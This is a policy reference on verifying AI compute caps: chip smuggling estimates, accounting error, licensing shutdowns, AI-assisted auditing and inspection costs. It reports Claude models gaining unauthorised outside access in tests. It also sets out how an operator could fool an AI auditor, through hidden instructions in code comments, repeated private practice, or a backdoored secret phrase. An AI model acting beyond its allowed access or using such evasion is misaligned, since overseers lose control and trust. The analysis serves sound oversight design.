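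Huang said in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire's account supports the second point. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. A count based only on Nvidia's direct sales would have missed those chips. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre.

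### Estimating what nobody has found

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were newer than the H100, so their combined capacity equalled about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI compute. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a lower estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 378,000 chips. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

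Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first, it added up 12 alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, involving about 157,000 chips, then lowered the figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for more than 80% of the listed chips, so the result depends heavily on two disputed cases. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

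The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute. Its central guess is 25%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but evidence about tax evasion can't narrow the range much. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, an 80% detection rate implies a total of 125,000, while a 10% rate implies a million.

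The second method starts with the black market in China:

smuggled chips ≈ number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share that passes through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers. It generally assumes that each handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. These figures come mostly from journalists who interviewed sellers, saw contracts or photographed the goods. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times and records the spread of totals.

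The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent, because they draw on some of the same cases and Epoch AI based parts of its second method on CNAS's earlier work.

CNAS used simulations to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled smugglers who use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers, and others who set up real cloud companies to place large orders. As a separate check, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

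These estimates are good evidence of large-scale smuggling and support a bigger enforcement budget, but they don't identify sites to inspect. Cases involving a specific company, shipment or machine have been discovered in various ways.

| Case | What exposed it | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Malaysian and Chinese server trade | Juniewicz's comparison of official statistics | Which shipments contained AI chips |
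| 50 shipments through Asian intermediaries | C4ADS's search of trade records | How many others the records omit |
| 56 chips at Chinese institutions | C4ADS's search of procurement records | Purchases outside the period searched |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | Import records and Nvidia's site visits | Whether any reached China |
| Blackwell rack in Shanghai | Journalists who found serial numbers in documents | Who moved it from Malaysia |
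| Super Micro servers | Federal investigators | Whether a court will convict |
| 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport | Customs officers | Who would have received them |
| 240,000 chips linked to Alice Huang | Two informants who spoke to journalists | Whether the number is right |

Data analysis alone exposed the trade gap and the C4ADS cases, which are either very broad or fairly small. The other cases needed people who could enter a building, question a witness or recognise that an obscure document mattered. Many of those people used records, so automation could give them better leads. A program could search loan documents and customs files for the serial numbers of restricted chips much faster than journalists can.

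### How large a cluster the accounts could miss

A verifier could try to calculate the number of hidden chips directly:

unaccounted for = produced − located − scrapped

Public figures are far too incomplete for finding undeclared chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, 4.5 million have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to lawful companies that haven't disclosed them.

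Even if records improved so much that governments had located nearly every chip and the accounts balanced exactly, a small uncertainty in each figure would still leave considerable room for cheating.

| Item | Chips | Assumed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20,200,000 | 1%, or 202,000 |
| Located | 19,700,000 | 0.5%, or 98,500 |
| Scrapped | 500,000 | 20%, or 100,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | about 246,000 |

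If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(202,000² + 98,500² + 100,000²) ≈ 246,000

The balance is zero, but the records are consistent with as many as 246,000 missing chips. That many H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Ruling out a missing cluster of 10,000 chips, the example used throughout this reference, would require a total error below 0.05%.

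A chip balance for a single company is much more sensitive to missing chips than a worldwide one. A 1% error in Megaspeed's recorded imports would be 1,360 chips, far too few to explain a shortfall of 50,000. By Epoch AI's conversion, the 50,000 missing chips have the capacity of about 111,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a month. A verifier should therefore compare serial numbers for each company and shipment instead of relying on one worldwide total.

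A careful violator could take a few chips from each of many companies. If 200 companies each report 50 chips as broken and scrapped, the violator can assemble a cluster of 10,000 without a conspicuous shortfall at any one company. Software could detect that these companies share a supplier or report more breakages than others. To find out whether the chips really broke, inspectors would have to ask for the remains.

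## Decisions that need human judgement

An inspector who asks for the remains of 50 scrapped chips may instead hear that a recycling contractor took them. A person then has to decide whether to believe this explanation and what to do if it is false. More sensors would settle some such disputes, but others would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Three reasons a task resists automation

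Sensors cannot record some facts, such as a private promise between two company directors or what a manager knew when signing a declaration. Other tasks are hard because the rule's terms are open to interpretation, so people who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether it was "one training run". Some decisions also need someone accountable, meaning a person or body with legal authority who has to give reasons and can be overruled.

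How to reduce the need for human judgement depends on why it is needed. Better records can let software check a fact that was hidden, and a legislature can replace a term that is open to interpretation with a precise one, but neither change makes a program answerable for its decisions. Governments can still leave small decisions to software, as some do when a speed camera triggers a fine, but drivers can dispute the fine before a person.

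| Task | Why it resists automation | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the real customer | Facts out of reach | Match names, payments and logins | Question directors and obtain private contracts |
| Telling a fault from a violation | Facts out of reach | Look for outages and similar failures elsewhere | Examine the equipment and question staff |
| Establishing intent | Facts out of reach | Search messages for warnings | Judge what the people involved knew |
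| Deciding whether two jobs are one run | Open terms | Trace the files each job used | Interpret the rule for a new arrangement |
| Granting an exemption | Open terms and accountability | Check the application and monitor its conditions | Weigh the benefit against the risk |
| Setting a penalty | Accountability | Calculate the size and length of the violation | Choose a proportionate penalty and justify it |
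| Hearing an appeal | Accountability | Assemble the evidence and find similar cases | Reconsider the decision, with power to reverse it |

CSIS wants the US Bureau of Industry and Security to have more investigators to find the real customers. These would include attachés who work with foreign governments to trace shell companies and shipments through third countries. Shared company registers would reduce the investigators' caseload but would not contain secret contracts that give someone else control of a company.

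Faults can look like violations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Logs could show that the access happened, but not why. Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the real internet. Similarly, when chips stop responding, a compute verifier has trouble telling whether the cause is a fault or a violation.

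Intent is harder still to establish. If the operator of the 10,000-chip run declares less than a third of its compute because its total omits a second site's logs, the size of the gap doesn't reveal whether an employee forgot the logs or deliberately removed them. An email warning the compliance team about the second site could be evidence that the operator knew its total was incomplete. Software could find that email among millions, but someone would have to judge whether the recipient had read and understood it. The "knowledge" test in American export law requires this kind of judgement.

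Suppose a developer trains two copies of an early model on different data, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and then averages their parameters to make one product. Software can trace both jobs and add them up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. But if the legislators never considered averaging, software cannot determine whether the law treats the two jobs as one run. Open terms like this need human judgement, but a regulator could settle the question once in published guidance, and software could then apply the answer to every similar case.

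Exemptions are harder to reduce to guidance. If a national weather service asks to train a forecasting model above a treaty cap, a program can check that the code and data concern the weather. But the treaty's drafters could not have listed every worthwhile purpose in advance, and other states will want to know that the exemption was not a favour. The official who grants it should have to publish reasons and set an expiry date.

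A fixed scale of penalties would be quick and would treat similar companies alike, which officials under pressure from lobbyists may not do, but it would punish a company that forgot to keep a log as severely as one that hid it. The EU caps fines at 3% of global turnover, so someone still has to choose the amount. Appeals are the least suitable for automation, because running the same program again on the same evidence produces the same answer. The person who hears an appeal has to be able to admit new evidence or find that the program applied the wrong rule.

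### Chips that stop without a valid licence

Under offline licensing, a chip runs very slowly once its licence expires, so the verifier can stop a job by refusing to renew the licence.

Speed is the main argument for such a system. The 10,000-chip run performs about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If investigators and a court need 60 days to deal with a violation, the operator can add 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, twice the EU's threshold for a whole model. If licences last ten days and the verifier blocks the next renewal, the operator can add at most 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

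Licensing could also avoid political delays. Nuclear inspectors refer apparent violations to states, which may not agree on a response. With licences, governments would agree on the response in advance, so a violator could not gain time by blocking a vote. Smuggled chips would be worth less, since a buyer who could not renew the licence would soon have a nearly useless chip.

The same mechanism can stop lawful work. Suppose a faulty meter blocks licence renewal for 10,000 chips and engineers take three days to find the fault. The operator loses 720,000 chip-hours, and a hospital that relies on those chips may lose a service it needs. Data centres with no outside connection could not renew their licences online, though staff could load them by hand. Longer licences would leave time to correct mistakes, but they would also give violators more time. With a 90-day licence, the operator could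 finish the example run before its chips slowed down.

A government that renews other countries' licences could also withhold them in an unrelated trade dispute. CSIS compares this risk to concerns about the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or abandoned purchases of the jet, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its embedded software. Chip buyers with the same worry might turn to other suppliers, which would weaken the controls.

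Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder, but it would bring back the political delay, because any of them could block it to protect an ally. If several governments had to approve every renewal, any one of them could shut down another's data centres by refusing. No voting rule eliminates both risks, so states would have to decide which risk is worse.

Licensing would also create a new target for attack. An attacker could steal the signing key and license forbidden work, or disable the servers and halt lawful work in many countries. CSIS warns that attackers could exploit chips that "call home" for surveillance or sabotage. A system that required signatures from any three of five institutions could withstand one stolen key or one disabled server, but it might not withstand a flaw in software that all five used.

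American legislators have been cautious about shutting down chips. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025 prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips to a later feasibility study. Due process normally lets the owner hear the allegation and answer it before an impartial decision-maker, which is hard to combine with a licence that expires overnight.

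Automatic shutdown is easiest to defend when the breach needs no interpretation, such as when a manufacturer's records show that thieves took a chip from a warehouse. It is much harder to defend for a compute cap, because it could stop a national research centre over a dispute about which jobs count. For caps, a brief automatic slowdown that a duty officer could lift within hours would be a better compromise.

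### A 35-second stop and a court hearing

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, in use by November 2026, that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes during training. The system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. That does not include the time needed to notice a problem and judge how serious it is.

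Deciding when to resume training can also take longer than stopping it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. A licensed chip would similarly slow down if its licence server failed for long enough. Stopping is reasonable for OpenAI, which bears the loss and can restart its own jobs, but a regulator that made the same choice would impose the loss on someone else, perhaps a company that had done nothing wrong.

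Anthropic's draft federal bill would have a judge decide whether to block an AI model. Politico published the draft in October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

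Breaking a compute limit would not by itself satisfy this test, because a FLOP total is not evidence of an imminent attack. The test was written for dangerous models, so a regulator enforcing a compute cap would need a different one.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is a serious flaw, because a judge who must weigh only the harm of blocking a model will tend not to block it.

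A court protects companies against officials who might block a model for political reasons. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft bill but sees it as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering it as a starting point was still a very bad sign.

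A stop can require a judge's order and still be fast. An operator with a system like Control Room could carry out the order in seconds, so most of the delay comes from reaching a decision. In urgent cases, American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. A compute law could allow a similar short stop on strong evidence, followed by a full hearing. An operator stopped by mistake would lose up to two weeks of work, so the law should provide compensation.

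### Can AI systems do the inspector's reading?

Large operators produce far more records than people can read. After finding its four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions for similar ones. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken a person more than 400 working years. The search found those four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

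In an earlier search in July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth incident in the missing set.

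These searches are good evidence that AI can do most of the reading, but they don't show how much it misses, because nobody has an independent count of the incidents in the 481 million transcripts. The initial scan also forwarded only transcripts with particular signs, which an operator with something to hide could learn to avoid. A verifier could measure some of the misses by planting known violations in the records. If the AI caught all of 60 planted cases, the verifier could be 95% confident that the AI misses no more than about 5% of similar cases. That limit might not apply to violations an operator had carefully disguised.

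Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is not independent, because a misaligned Claude could have a reason to approve a reassuring assessment.

A more ambitious idea is for an AI to examine an operator's secrets and report only a verdict. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes the basic arrangement, in which two parties run code they have both reviewed on inputs that each keeps private, and learn only the final result. If that code included an AI auditor, an inspection could work like this:

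1. Both sides agree on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give.
2. The operator loads its code, logs and documents into a sealed computer, perhaps in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.
3. The computer uses attestation to show that it is running the agreed model.
4. The model reads the material and releases one answer, such as "consistent with the declaration" or "inspect further". The computer then erases everything else.

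Human inspectors cannot offer this kind of secrecy because their memories cannot be erased. However, a state might still break into the sealed computer.

The operator could also try to manipulate the AI auditor. It might hide instructions to the auditor in a code comment, or describe a forbidden experiment as routine testing. If both sides have a copy of the auditor's model, the operator can practise on it in private. If each new version of a disguised file has an independent 1% chance of passing, the operator has a 95% chance of finding one that works within 300 attempts. The verifier can make practice less useful by waiting until the operator has submitted hashes of its files and then drawing the auditor's questions at random from a large agreed set.

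Rival states would also have to trust the model. A developer could train it to approve any file that contained a secret phrase, and the other side might never find the phrase. Attestation can establish that the agreed model ran, but not that it is fair. The Advisory Board judges that current methods for understanding how AI models work internally cannot reliably verify the models to other parties.

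Each side could instead supply its own auditor, and an objection from either one would lead to a human inspection. A hidden phrase in one model would then be less useful, because the other model would still check the file. But a state could make its auditor object to everything to harass its rival, so the treaty would have to limit how many inspections each side could demand.

Secrecy also conflicts with the right to appeal. A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit but doesn't tell the operator what to contest. A 500-word explanation could carry about 11,000 bits (roughly 650 tokens at 17 bits each), enough for more than 40 encryption keys of 256 bits. One solution is to keep the explanation inside the sealed site and let a small group of inspectors acceptable to both sides read it if the operator appeals. They would see some of the secrets, but only in disputed cases.

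These problems are milder for a domestic regulator. It can choose the model, run it on its own machines and give the company its reasons without revealing them to a foreign state. It could sensibly let AI do most of the reading now, if an official checked the evidence before making a finding against anyone.

### What reviewers need to see

Any auditor, human or AI, can judge only the material it receives. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of how much access matters, although they concern model safety rather than compute. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on AI that automates research and development. METR had seen some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

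The clearest example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked from the company's internal version of the August report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

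Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, and so could an AI auditor, however carefully it read.

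Even these reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic now lets METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The October and November reviews cover different subjects, so greater access may not explain why their findings differ.

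Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Compute inspectors should have at least this right. An operator may have good reasons to keep a network diagram secret, but readers need to know whether the inspectors' conclusion depends on it.

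It also matters who chooses and pays the reviewer. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc. Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Compute auditors would have the same incentive. A regulator could reduce it by assigning auditors to operators and paying the auditors from a mandatory fee on all operators.

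## Error rates and costs of machines and inspectors

There will be far fewer auditors than chips to oversee. A monitoring system that flags operators too readily wastes auditors' time on lawful ones, but raising the threshold for a flag means missing more violations. The best threshold depends on how rare violations are, how much it costs to follow up a flag, and how much harm a missed violation does.

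### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. The monitor flags 99% of violating sites and 1% of lawful ones. On average, one round of checks produces:

real flags: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false flags: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

The "99% accurate" monitor flags about 11 sites, but only about one of them (9%) is a violator.

The monitor is still useful because inspectors make 11 visits instead of 1,000 and have a 99% chance of visiting the violator. A flag raises the probability that a site is in violation from 0.1% to 9%, which is high enough to justify a visit but far too low to justify a penalty.

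In general, if p is the share of sites in violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are real = (p × d) ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The table applies this formula to 1,000 sites.

| Sites in violation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sites flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.1% | 2 | 50% |
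| 1 | 99% | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 20 | 50% |

When violations are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are real far more than improving detection does. False flags also accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor checks 1,000 compliant sites every week, a 1% false-alarm rate per check produces about 520 false flags a year. Developers should therefore report false alarms per site per year as well as per test.

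Smuggled chips are much more common than violators in this example. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China is about 2.3% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts worldwide. If a location check also caught 99% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of compliant chips, about 70% of its flags would be correct. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, about half would be correct.

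However, a location check may not achieve a 1% false-alarm rate. IAPS expects that more than half of lawful chips could reply too slowly to prove they are nearby. If that happened and the verifier flagged every such chip, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. The verifier could ping each chip many times and keep the fastest reply, which helps if temporary congestion causes the delay but not if the cable takes a long route.

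A 9% success rate is reasonable by the standard of current inspections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is using American goods as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94. Although specialists were supposed to select high-risk shipments, only about 6% of the checks found signs of a violation.

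Other programmes may do better. Just under a third of the State Department's defence export checks closed in fiscal year 2025 had unfavourable results, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The two programmes cover different goods and choose their cases differently, so the gap doesn't show that one has better inspectors.

### From one chip to a whole fleet

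A rate that seems low for one chip can be unmanageable for a large fleet. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single GPU. If 100,000 GPUs each had the same rate, the total would be:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If each alarm required a check, a fleet of this size, with 11,400 alarms an hour, would require more checks than that every ten minutes.

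This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one alarm, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour. The chip was also mostly idle, unlike those in a commercial fleet. Kimpson tried other thresholds and alarm rules, and the monitor never raised more than four false alarms while the chip was idle or two while it was generating text. Even counts this low would mean a huge number of false alarms across a fleet.

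The verifier can investigate fewer false alarms by pooling alarms across chips, since a large training run uses many chips at once. Suppose it divides the 100,000 GPUs into 100 groups of 1,000 and investigates a group only when at least 20 of its chips are in alarm at once. Kimpson's results suggest that an idle chip is in false alarm at most about 0.1% of the time, so an idle group would average at most about one chip in alarm at any moment. If false alarms are independent across chips, 20 at once would almost never happen.

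However, an operator could train on 19 chips in each group, or 1,900 in all, without triggering an investigation. At 40% utilisation, 1,900 H100s would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26, so pooling this coarse works much better for a high limit than for a low one. A second rule could flag any chip that stays in alarm for hours, because Kimpson's false alarm was brief and a training run that matters has to last for weeks.

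The weakest assumption in this calculation is that false alarms are independent. In Kimpson's five recordings of text generation, the monitor wrongly flagged five windows, the first in each recording, apparently because something about starting the job looked unusual. If an operator restarted thousands of jobs after a software update, thousands of chips might raise an alarm together. The update could explain all of these alarms, but an operator could also start a forbidden job during the update and give the same explanation.

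Combining evidence over time helps too. In the simulated data centre described earlier, a program that did this raised three false alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, 100 data centres would produce about one false alarm a week, which a small team could investigate. The power readings were simulated, though, and readings from real data centres may be noisier.

The verifier can also run a second automatic check before sending inspectors. Suppose software examines the logs of the 11 flagged sites, clears 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones. On average, about two sites remain flagged, and nearly half of those flags are real. The overall detection rate falls from 99% to 94%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If one software update causes false readings from both a power sensor and a network tap, the tap will correct few of the sensor's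 errors.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Lowering the threshold catches more violators but requires more visits. The total annual cost of a monitoring system is roughly:

total cost = M + c × n + H × q

M is the cost of running the monitor, c is the cost of following up on one flag, n is the expected number of flags, H is the harm from one missed violation, and q is the expected number of missed violations.

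Suppose the monitor for the 1,000 sites costs $1 million a year and makes one decision about each site. Each visit costs $50,000, and inspectors who visit a violating site always find the violation. These figures are illustrative. The table compares three thresholds with checking nothing and with visiting every site.

| Approach | Expected visits | Cost of checking | Chance of missing the violator | Cheapest when a miss costs |
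|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | $0 | 100% | Less than $1.2 million |
| High threshold: 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 2 | $1.1 million | 10% | $1.2 million to $5 million |
| Middle threshold: 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 11 | $1.5 million | 1% | $5 million to $500 million |
| Low threshold: 99.9% detection, 10% false alarms | 101 | $6 million | 0.1% | $500 million to $44 billion |
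| Visits to every site, no monitor | 1,000 | $50 million | 0% | More than $44 billion |

If a missed violation would do $100 million of harm, the middle threshold has the lowest total expected cost, about $2.5 million. If it would do $1 billion of harm, the low threshold is cheaper than the middle one, at about $7 million compared with about $11.5 million. The verifier should then use the low threshold and accept 90 more visits a year, almost all of them to lawful operators.

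This helps explain why people may agree about how well the sensors work but disagree about how much inspection AI needs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that export enforcement broadly aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, and that preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Under that aim, one missed shipment is tolerable because investigators may catch the same ring later. Someone who thinks a single secret training run could cause a catastrophe would set H so high that visiting every site would seem worth the expense.

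The choice of threshold depends as much on the response to a flag as on the harm of a miss. Suppose the system automatically stops 10,000 chips for three days whenever it flags a site. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each false alarm costs the operator an extra $1.44 million. The harm of a miss would then have to reach about $15 billion, instead of $500 million, to justify the low threshold. A verifier that only sends inspectors can therefore use a much more sensitive monitor than one that stops chips automatically.

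Cryptographic proofs shift costs from inspectors to machines. Even with Anthropic's FlashProve, proving a reply takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, and older systems needed far more. Machine costs are therefore very high if the operator proves every reply, but a valid proof leaves little for an inspector to investigate. Power sensors probably cost less to run and leave more work for inspectors.

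The model also treats the number of violators as fixed, although better detection may discourage some operators from cheating. CSET expects location checks to deter some smuggling but considers the amount unknowable. A count of the violators a monitor catches leaves out those it deters, so it understates the monitor's value. A regulator that relied on that count might cut a system's budget because deterrence had left fewer violators to catch.

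### Comparing pings and visits by cost

The best direct comparison of electronic checks with inspections is CSET's simulation of ways to locate chips. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen modelled more than 10 million scenarios and calculated, for each, what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each method should detect. According to Tavenner's interview, inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

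Running 10 million scenarios makes it unlikely that the result depends on one lucky choice of figures. However, the scenarios are simulated rather than drawn from real smuggling, so the finding is only as reliable as the ranges used for the inputs. The hardest input to estimate is how often smugglers would defeat the ping.

A simple calculation shows how much evasion pings could tolerate and still be cheaper per chip found. Suppose a year of pings costs $1 per chip and an inspection costs $50 per chip, the figure for a $50,000 visit to a site with 1,000 chips. If both methods caught every diverted chip they checked, pings would find 50 times as many per dollar. Smugglers would have to defeat 98% of the pings before inspections did equally well:

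1 − (1 ÷ 50) = 0.98

Even if pings missed 95% of diverted chips, they would still cost less than visits per diverted chip found. But a verifier deciding how to spend its whole budget needs to know how many more diverted chips each method would find per extra dollar, as well as each method's average cost. Once it pings every chip regularly, spending more on pings adds little, and visits may be the best way to find the chips that pings missed.

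Evasion may also be all or nothing. Tee and Happel want to avoid the risk of a smuggler extracting a chip's signing key. If a smuggler found a way to do this, it would probably work on other chips of the same model, and the smuggler could sell the technique. The evasion rate might then rise quickly from almost zero to almost 100%, so an average rate is a poor guide to this risk. Some inspectors are worth keeping even if they cost more per chip found, because they can see that racks are empty when an operator has extracted the chips' keys.

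Running the ping system would probably cost little compared with the rest of enforcement. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than $1 per chip for the whole period. The estimate does not cover securing the system against a state that can extract keys, or following up flags.

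If an automated system wrongly flagged 1% of a million chips once a year, it would produce 10,000 false flags. Clearing each one by phone and email might take half an hour, for a total of 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Sending an inspector each time at $50,000 a visit would cost $500 million. Many flags would come from the same site and need only one visit, but the verifier would still have to settle most of them remotely.

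### How many visits BIS can make

In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of controlled goods in 73 countries, 54 of them before shipment and 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, according to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress. On that count, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week.

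Officers must also arrange visits with embassies and foreign governments, travel and write reports, so they cannot spend long at each place. Inspecting a large data centre would take much longer than a typical check. If each inspection occupied two officers for a week, 11 officers could inspect about 225 sites in a 45-week year if they did nothing else. The middle threshold's 11 visits would take about 5% of their time, and the low threshold's 101 visits would take nearly half. Visiting all 1,000 sites would take more than four years.

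The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) estimated $239 million for the bureau's defence-related work, about twice what Congress had approved for 2024. The administration has since requested $450 million for the whole bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not close the gap.

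Private auditors could add capacity sooner. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that companies compete to provide audits that meet BIS's standards, and that auditors face penalties if they fail to carry out their approved plans. IAPS estimates that three full-time staff at BIS could start the programme in two to five months, and that six to 14 could run it. The estimate, which IAPS calls highly uncertain, does not include the auditors themselves.

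After a possible violation is detected, investigating and closing the case generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases concerning exports to Russia or Belarus during the two years that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined, and had closed only seven by the time of the audit. Unless BIS also gets more investigators and lawyers, faster detection would mostly add to the backlog.

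### Mistakes that inspectors make

The cost table assumes that inspectors always find a violation when they visit the right site. If they find only 90% of violations, the chance of missing the violator at the middle threshold rises from 1% to almost 11%:

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109

Lowering the sensor's threshold barely helps, because the sensor is no longer the main weakness. Even if it detected 99.9% of violations, the overall chance of missing one would be 10%. Sending a second, independent team to every flagged site would cut that chance to about 2% and cost another $550,000. In this example, money is much better spent on improving inspection than on a more sensitive sensor.

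Human error can begin with the choice of which shipments to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the BIS specialists who chose shipments for end-use checks and found that most did not know about or use the official targeting guidelines. One specialist reviewed the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. None did a formal risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and tracked suspicious ones in spreadsheets, which the auditors considered slow and error-prone.

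The records of the visits were also weak. BIS did not keep all its documents centrally, and inspectors' evidence did not always reach the supervisors who approved the ratings. Specialists sometimes failed to open a lead after an unfavourable check. Ordinary software could do such tasks well. For example, it could rank shipments by the same criteria every time and keep a file open until someone has attached the evidence. BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations.

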